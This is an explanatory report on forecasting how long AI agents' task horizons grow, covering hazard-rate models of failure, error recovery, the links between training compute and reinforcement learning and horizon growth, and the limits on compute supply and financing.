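These results led Ord to conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. The natural interpretation is that an agent that gets through the opening of a task has understood it, and that people are better than agents at noticing and repairing their mistakes after that. Ord's earlier paper had already noted that the people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

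Another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Averaged over both kinds, its 50% horizon is 111 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes. The ratio is 5.3, close to what Kwa and colleagues found. The average risk falls over time because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mainly easy ones.

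*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that this problem is general. Any logistic curve of METR's type with a ratio of four or more could come equally well from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk or from tasks in which the risk rises. We therefore cannot use the ratios of five and 11, or a Weibull shape below 1, to determine whether agents recover from errors.

Repeated runs of the same task suggest that differences in risk between tasks matter a great deal. On many tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeds in every run or fails in every run, which is hard to reconcile with all tasks having the same risk of failure per minute. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that when risk is allowed to vary between tasks, the estimated 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or the average over all tasks.

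Transcripts of agents at work are better evidence about recovery than the shape of a curve. Kwa and colleagues classified the failures in 31 runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that had not worked, and o1 failed this way twice. But o1 gave up too early 16 times, compared with eight for GPT-4. The samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the counts show that agents got better at one kind of recovery but don't show how much this lengthened the horizon.

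Hamilton's results do support one part of Ord's original account. Newer models improved through a larger scale $s$, while the shape $k$ barely changed and had no clear relation to model size. With $k$ fixed, a larger $s$ multiplies the task length at every success rate by the same factor, which would explain why Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success.

It is still unclear how long a task AI agents can complete at the reliability most businesses want. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, and each fits better for seven of the 14 models Hamilton compared. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

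### Following a simple plan for thousands of steps

METR's tasks require knowledge, planning and execution, so a failure could come from any of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, a model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and had no decisions to make.

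The first experiment tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for longer than smaller ones that did equally well on the first turn, so a short test would have missed most of the difference between them.

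The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so their risk of error wasn't constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. A model tends to make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in the text it is continuing, perhaps because it has learned to continue text the way it began. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy when a long history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

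Reasoning removed this effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six numbers reliably. Among models that reason, these were the largest numbers of steps completed in one turn with at least 80% accuracy:

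| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied failures per step, if the risk is constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, but by a factor of 18 in the number of steps.

Adding numbers from a list is very different from debugging software, where an agent can choose between plans and go back to fix an error. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. But the experiment shows that the arithmetic of the half-life model applies to real language models, and that the risk of failure at each step can depend on what has happened so far.

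Reliability on the same steps can also depend on how long the whole task is. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, on chains of multiplications and additions. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model ran each version eight times and got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a similar problem at 48 and 96 steps.

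The model did even worse in the second half of the long chains. The share of runs with all 48 steps correct was about 50 percentage points lower than expected from the first 24 steps if the risk of error at each step had stayed constant. In a later experiment, the model received the correct result of step 24 and did the remaining steps as a new task, and its error rate returned to the level of a short task. An agent could get some of the same benefit by splitting its work into short pieces, if it could check each intermediate result.

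If longer tasks make individual steps harder in agents' normal work too, a forecaster who measures reliability on short tasks will overestimate the horizon. But developers could then lengthen it in two ways, by reducing mistakes in general and by reducing the extra mistakes that come with length. Nobody has yet measured how many extra mistakes length causes on METR's tasks.

### Why some expect faster-than-exponential growth

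In the half-life model one mistake is fatal, but an agent that finds and repairs a mistake can carry on. Suppose it makes mistakes at a rate of $e$ per step and repairs a share $r$ of them. Only the rest end the task, so

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{e\,(1-r)}$$

An agent that makes one mistake per hundred steps and repairs none has a horizon of 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, the horizon is about 690 steps, and if it repairs all of them, the horizon is unlimited. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon.

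Some forecasters therefore expect the doubling time to shrink. Planning, checking and correcting are general skills, and an agent that has mastered them on two-week projects may need to learn little more for four-week ones. If agents repaired 60% of their mistakes and that share rose by ten percentage points a year, then under the formula the horizon would grow by a third in the first year, grow by half in the second, double in the third and become infinite in the fourth.

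This conclusion depends on the share of mistakes that are repaired rising in equal steps to 100%. If developers instead halve the share of unrepaired mistakes every year, the horizon doubles every year, so growth stays exponential. The last few per cent of mistakes may well be the hardest to repair, because they include some that look correct to the agent that made them.

We can't yet tell from past horizons whether growth is exponential or whether the growth rate itself is rising. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits both models to METR's data. Under exponential growth, agents would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the growth rate rises, they would reach it between mid-2028 and early 2032. These 95% intervals overlap.

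A more dramatic argument defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below that of METR's human testers. If the agent's success curve becomes as flat as the human one, the two may never cross. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, uses this definition to calculate a horizon of more than 800,000 years for Claude Opus 4.5. The post does not present this as a realistic estimate. If well-paid people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the same calculation gives 35.9 minutes. A measure this sensitive to one assumption about human effort is not evidence of faster-than-exponential growth.

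Hamilton's estimates count mildly against the argument, since agents that were learning to recover should have moved towards the human shape of 0.37, and up to early 2026 they had not. But mixtures of tasks affect those estimates too. A steady or lengthening doubling time over several generations of models, all tested on the same tasks of a week or more, would be stronger evidence against the argument. A drop in success between one-week and two-week tasks as steep as the one between one-hour and two-hour tasks would also count against it. Evaluators could test recovery by planting errors in half-finished projects of different lengths and recording what share of the errors agents find and fix. If that share levelled off well below 100%, there would be no reason to expect runaway growth in the horizon.

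### Why failure rates fall at all

One theory, much debated on online forums, is that the horizon mostly reflects the supply of relevant training data. In this theory, a task is made up of subtasks, and a longer task has more of them. An agent fails when a task includes a subtask it has not learned to do. If it can't do 2% of the subtasks in a field, it will usually fail on tasks with more than about 35 of them. To double its horizon, developers have to halve that 2% by training it on more examples of similar work.

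The theory can produce an exponential trend with one further assumption, that failures follow a power law in the amount of relevant data, $D$:

$$\text{failure rate} \propto D^{-\alpha} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{horizon} \propto D^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is one half, for example, each doubling of the horizon takes four times as much data. As long as developers multiply their data by the same factor every year, the horizon grows exponentially. If the data grows more slowly, so does the horizon. The theory also implies that training on software tasks will do little to lengthen the horizon in fields where examples are scarce, which fits the large differences METR found between horizons for software and computer use.

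Critics object that the amount of data needed is not fixed. People learn to manage projects lasting years from far fewer examples than a language model sees, so better methods could let agents complete longer tasks without more data. Defenders of the theory reply that even a quick learner needs some relevant experience, but they concede that the theory doesn't easily explain why the same trained model succeeds more often when it has more time to reason.

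The results of Sinha and colleagues are a further problem for the theory in its pure form. Every step in their task is the same, and most of their models could do it almost perfectly once but failed when they had to repeat it, so a missing skill can't explain those failures. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents fail both because they lack skills and because they are unreliable, since they fail some tasks every time and others only sometimes. The theory is also currently hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of how much of a developer's data is relevant to a given task.

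The half-life arithmetic is the same whether data, larger models or longer reasoning lowers the failure rate. If the failure rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why the halvings should be regular. A power law would explain it, with data or some other input as $D$. The horizon would then keep doubling at the same pace only while developers kept multiplying that input at the same rate.

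## Training compute as the driver

Training compute is the obvious candidate for such an input. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

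Developers also use compute for experiments, which are smaller training runs that show which new ideas are worth using in a big one. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine both uses in one causal model. They use it to give a reason why the time horizon has grown exponentially and to predict what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

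### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has four quantities. $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $E$ is experimental compute, and $A$ is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms. If new methods get as much out of one FLOP as older methods got out of two, $A$ doubles. The product $AC$ is therefore effective training compute, and the horizon is some smooth function $F$ of it:

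$$Y = F(AC)$$

Algorithms improve through experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda, \beta > 0$$

This is a standard model of how research produces ideas, from the economist Charles Jones, with experimental compute as the only input. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. More experiments speed up progress, but each further percentage gain takes more experiments as the algorithms improve.

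Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up, the ratio $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$ rises and their progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, the ratio falls and progress slows down. Growth settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

$$\frac{d\log A}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\log E}{dt}$$

Compute has grown so quickly that half of any gap from this steady rate should close within months.

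Differentiating the logarithm of $Y = F(AC)$ then gives the growth rate of the horizon:

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\log C}{dt} + \frac{d\log A}{dt}\right), \qquad \gamma = \left.\frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log C}\right|_{A}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, $C$ and $E$ both grow as fast as their sum, and the two equations combine into

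$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and total research compute grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that requires $\gamma$ to have been constant too, which means that $F$ is a power law. As long as $F$ remains a power law, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If a developer that had quadrupled its compute every year started only doubling it, the growth rate of its compute would halve, and a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become 14 months.

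### A seven-year delay

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. Converting dollars to FLOP required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. They found that compute and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. They then projected compute to 2030 using OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On these projections, compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows.

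| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | About 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because the slowdown affects only the growth that comes after it. If the growth rate halves in January 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached one year later arrives one year late, and one that it would have reached three years later arrives three years late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more growth at the slower rate to reach the same task length.

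Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and the delays are sensitive to the shape of $F$. When they assumed diminishing returns to compute, which fitted their data slightly better, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Increasing returns would shorten the delays.

The model's most contestable assumption is that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress. In the model, a developer with a fixed stock of chips improves its algorithms by a smaller percentage each year, and a million additional AI researchers would make no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms so effectively that progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

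Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast only slightly. If staff grow by a factor of 1.6 a year and labour matters as much as estimated for OpenAI, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI could increase effective research labour much faster than hiring does. If effective labour grew fourfold a year, then by the same formula horizon growth would be only about 15% slower than before, even with compute growth halved.

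Davidson (2026) provides some evidence on this assumption. *Updates from METR report* argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic without compute limiting it, which rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck a little later. Some algorithms may also work only at large scale, and developers could not discover those without larger training runs.

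### Several explanations for the same line

Even if training compute does not drive the time horizon, the two would still have risen together, because almost everything else in the industry was rising too. Researchers call this an identification problem because the data fit several causal explanations equally well and so cannot be used to identify the right one.

Take an invented developer whose horizon quadruples every year while its compute quadruples and its research staff doubles. In doublings per year, the horizon grows by 2, compute by 2 and staff by 1. If the horizon depends on both inputs, then

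$$2 = 2a + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the effects of compute and staff. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Three of them give the same past but different futures:

| Explanation | $a$ | $b$ | Doubling time so far | Doubling time if compute only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 1 | 0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Staff alone | 0 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
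| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 8 months |

A line based only on the calendar date fits task length just as well as one based on training compute. Ten more years of the same trend would make these fits look more impressive but wouldn't show which variable drives the growth.

Growth in compute is also hard to separate from growth in staff in the real figures, because both are faster at Anthropic than at OpenAI. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post, puts yearly staff growth at 2 times for OpenAI, 2.4 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times for Google DeepMind. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

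Growth in one input can also cause growth in another. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute when its researchers become more productive, since they have more ideas to test. Allowing for that extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

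### What could separate the drivers

The clearest evidence on how training compute affects task length comes from models of different sizes that a developer releases at the same time. The same people built them with nearly identical algorithms, so a difference in the length of tasks they can complete is mostly an effect of training compute.

Whitfill and colleagues made this comparison with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which together span about four orders of magnitude in training compute. They inferred the horizon from scores on other benchmarks for most of the 30 data points. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for all models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed each group its own starting level.

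The line levelled off among the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses the extra compute inefficiently. Correcting for this raised the share to 95% but did not remove all of the levelling.

The slope, $\gamma$, was about 0.45. Ten times as much training compute would therefore make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon through training compute alone would take 4.6 times as much.

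This estimate suggests that larger training runs directly caused only about half of the long-run growth. If training compute quadruples every year, a slope of 0.45 gives 0.9 doublings of the horizon per year, compared with 1.7 if the horizon doubles every seven months. The rest has to come from better algorithms, which improved about 3.5-fold a year by the paper's estimate. Comparing model sizes cannot show whether experimental compute, researchers or something else produced those improvements. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish their model from others in which $\gamma$ is constant.

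Forecasts depend heavily on what causes algorithmic improvements. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress halves with it, the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14. If algorithms keep improving at the old rate despite the slowdown in compute, it rises only to about 9.5 months.

Comparisons between developers could also help. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Yet Cotra noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured by January 2026. If OpenAI also used two and a half times as much compute for training, a slope of 0.45 implies that its horizon should have been about one and a half times as long as Anthropic's. Either Anthropic had better methods or it put a larger share of its compute into training, and its total bill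 does not show which.

A sudden increase in a developer's compute would also show how much a lack of chips had limited its experiments. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic's staff could not have grown as quickly, so the effect of the extra chips could be judged by comparing the pace of algorithmic improvement before and after. A developer could test this in a more controlled way by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they find.

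Only the developers have the data for such comparisons, and they have commercial reasons to keep it secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

### How long compute can keep growing

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew even faster, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. It grew about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

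The world's supply of AI computing power has grown more slowly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate.

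OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. They had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's supply triples, have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the supply. Competition for chips has already raised the hourly price of renting one by about 30% in 2026.

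Since OpenAI's compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, the compute model implies that the horizon should double about as often as compute does:

| Yearly growth in compute | Where such growth would come from | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025 | 6 months |
| 3 times | The world's total supply in 2025 | 8 months |
| 2.5 times | New chips sold since 2024 | 9 months |
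| 1.3 times | Constant spending, with chips 30% better value each year | 32 months |

Growth would take several years to reach the rate in the last row after spending stopped rising, because even constant spending adds a lot of chips to a stock that is still small.

Money is the most visible constraint. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (June 2026) showed that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

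Developers may still be able to finance this growth for a while. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of the company that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing will become harder once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share, because quadrupling compute every year would then require total capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

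Estimates based on electric power give similar totals. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, somewhat less than the earlier threefold. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so the additional ten gigawatts would cost about $380 billion. If OpenAI instead kept tripling its capacity every year, it would need about 150 gigawatts by the end of 2029, and that year's construction would cost almost $4 trillion.

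Chip supply depends increasingly on memory. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy, makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. A memory shortage can therefore delay chip production even when processors are plentiful. But supply can also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

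The growth of compute depends on construction time as well as cost. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put newly delivered chips to work in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Sites, grid connections and chip factories take longer, and in 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that increasingly long lead times would slow the growth of compute. Local opposition to data centres can add delays. A developer that loses one site can look for another, so opposition would slow the overall trend only if it became common in most places with spare power.

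Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, according to Epoch AI. Demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. If research's share of a developer's compute fell from 60% to 40% in a year when the total quadrupled, research compute would grow only 2.7-fold. Forecasters who track total compute would then overestimate the growth of research compute, the part that lengthens the horizon.

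### The forecast a year later

Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown beginning in about 2028, so nobody can test it yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The compute model therefore predicts that task length will double about every seven months in 2026, roughly matching the old trend.

The horizon has grown faster than the model predicts. As of May 2026, METR had seen no evidence of a slowdown, and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is about half the predicted one.

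Today's horizon of 27 hours is also higher than the old trend implied, which makes some of the predicted delays much shorter. Even at seven months per doubling, the horizon at 50% success would reach one month in mid-2028, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so most of the four-year delay disappears.

A slowdown could still delay the 80% milestone. If today's 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is a little over five hours, about five doublings short of one month. At seven months per doubling, it would reach one month in late 2029. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, it would reach one month in mid-2031.

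Compute growth also cannot explain the faster pace by itself. If the horizon and compute still grew at the same rate, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would require about ten times as much compute each year. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and cheaper computing raises its compute growth to perhaps fivefold. Based on the slope from the Llama and Qwen models, a fivefold increase in training compute gives about one doubling of the horizon a year, compared with 3.3 at the recent pace. Unless the returns to training compute have risen sharply since those models came out, about two-thirds of the current growth must come from changes in how developers train and run their models.

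## Reinforcement learning and the faster growth since 2024

Developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL) during 2024, and time horizons seem to have started growing faster at about the same time. If RL caused the faster growth, it could account for much of the growth that larger training runs do not explain. But the faster growth may not last, because a developer can raise RL from almost nothing to a large share of its budget only once.

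### Whether growth changed pace

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, though the index's scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon had grown 40% faster since October 2024.

METR's figures show more clearly on its newer tasks than on its older ones that growth has sped up. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days on the new suite, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. On the original suite, the interval was 129 to 211 days, so growth might not have sped up.

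Statisticians usually test for a change of pace by comparing a straight line with a broken one, whose slope changes at a date called the breakpoint. The broken line always fits at least as well, because it is the same as the straight line when both segments have the same slope. With noisy data it nearly always fits better. For example, it could break just before the newest model and then pass exactly through that model's data point. A better fit alone therefore does not show that the pace changed.

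A fair test penalises the broken line for its flexibility. One common penalty is part of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which a lower score is better:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the models and the line, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters, while a broken line has four because it adds a second slope and a breakpoint. METR's original data included 17 models that set a record when they came out, so the broken line scores better only if it reduces RSS by more than 28%.

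A forum user ran this test on METR's record-setting models, and the broken line scored better. The user then refitted the broken line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. In half of the refits, the breakpoint fell between late February and early May 2024, but in one in twenty it fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. BIC also penalizes the broken line slightly too little here, because trying every possible breakpoint date gives it many chances to fit noise.

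In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a stricter test of how well curves predict the scores of models released later. It covered four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the WeirdML benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It used each curve to predict scores over the next six months, then added one data point and repeated the process. A flexible curve does well on this test only if the pattern it fits continues in later data.

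On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion stayed the same when Epoch AI adjusted for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress. But several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well. The data therefore show that growth sped up, but not whether it did so once, in 2024, or has been speeding up gradually.

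On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their RL on such conditions. If so, RL has sped up progress mainly on the kinds of task that developers train for. But the evidence is thin, because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

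The timing does not clearly show that RL caused the faster growth. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, several months after the forum user's most likely breakpoint, and some models without long chains of thought were already on the faster trend. Developers may have been using RL on coding tasks before they trained models to reason at length. Commenters suspected that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for a model released in mid-2024. Developers also increased RL, written reasoning and inference compute within a few months of one another, so we can't separate their effects by finding a breakpoint.

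### How a model learns from graded attempts

To train an agent with RL, a developer needs environments and graders. An environment is a setting in which the agent can act, such as a command line and a copy of a software project that contains a bug. A grader is usually a program that decides whether the agent succeeded, for example by running hidden tests on the repaired code. According to a summary of a 2025 talk at AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, one attraction of this approach is that the builder of an environment has to be able to check an answer but does not need to supply one.

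Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure. The model attempts the same problem 16 times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

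The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is called the advantage. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

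If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful only if the model succeeds at it some of the time. As the model improves, many of its old tasks become too easy to teach it anything, and the developer needs harder ones.

RL also provides little information for the computation it uses. Pretraining compares every word the model predicts with the real next word, whereas in RL the model may work for hours on a task and receive only a pass or a fail. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute as pretraining does. The gap is likely to widen as tasks become longer, unless graders can also give credit for intermediate steps.

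The tasks behind METR's main chart are close to ideal for reinforcement learning because they are self-contained and a program can score them. A developer who has never seen METR's tasks can build thousands of others with the same two features.

### Why a small start allows a burst

Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fourfold every year, and RL starts at 1% of it. RL compute can then grow 16-fold a year without much effect on anything else, but only for a while:

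| Year | Total training compute | RL compute | RL's share | Growth in pretraining compute that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 1 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 3.9 times |
| 2 | 1,600 | 256 | 16% | 3.5 times |
| 3 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 64% | 1.7 times |

A further 16-fold increase in year 4 would take RL compute to 65,536, more than twice the developer's entire budget of 25,600. If RL's share instead stays at 64%, RL compute grows fourfold a year, the same rate as the total budget. Forecasters who had measured only the first three years would have no warning of this slowdown.

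In this example, the horizon would still grow faster after the catch-up than before it. Suppose the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 months during the catch-up, and that growth in RL caused the entire difference. RL then added 1.6 horizon doublings a year while RL compute doubled four times a year. Once RL compute doubles only twice a year, RL adds 0.8 horizon doublings a year. If the other drivers contribute as before, the horizon doubles about every 4.8 months. The doubling time would return to seven months only if further RL compute had almost no effect, or if RL had displaced other work that used to lengthen the horizon.

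In practice, developers also began by using a similarly small share of their training compute for RL. Khatri and colleagues report that RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. RL compute then grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Ord explains that such increases at first added little to the total compute used for training. If RL for o1 used 1% as much compute as pretraining and RL for o3 used 10%, the tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only about 9%. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not reached it but were probably close.

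### The forecast of a slowdown

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* based its forecast of a slowdown on this argument. In its main scenario, growth begins to slow in 2026 and the horizon is back to doubling every seven months by 2027.

Even a temporary burst of faster growth would leave agents permanently ahead of the old trend. If two horizons start out equal, one that doubles every 3.5 months will be about 11 times as long after two years as one that doubles every seven months. At the slower pace, reaching the same length would take another two years. According to the post, developers achieved the faster growth without increasing their total compute any faster than before, which suggests that a new training method can temporarily make progress much less dependent on compute.

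The slowdown has not appeared in METR's trend. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace that the post expected to end. This counts against a slowdown early in 2026, but a recent one could have barely changed the average. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for two and a half years and then every seven months for five months, the average doubling time would be 3.9 months.

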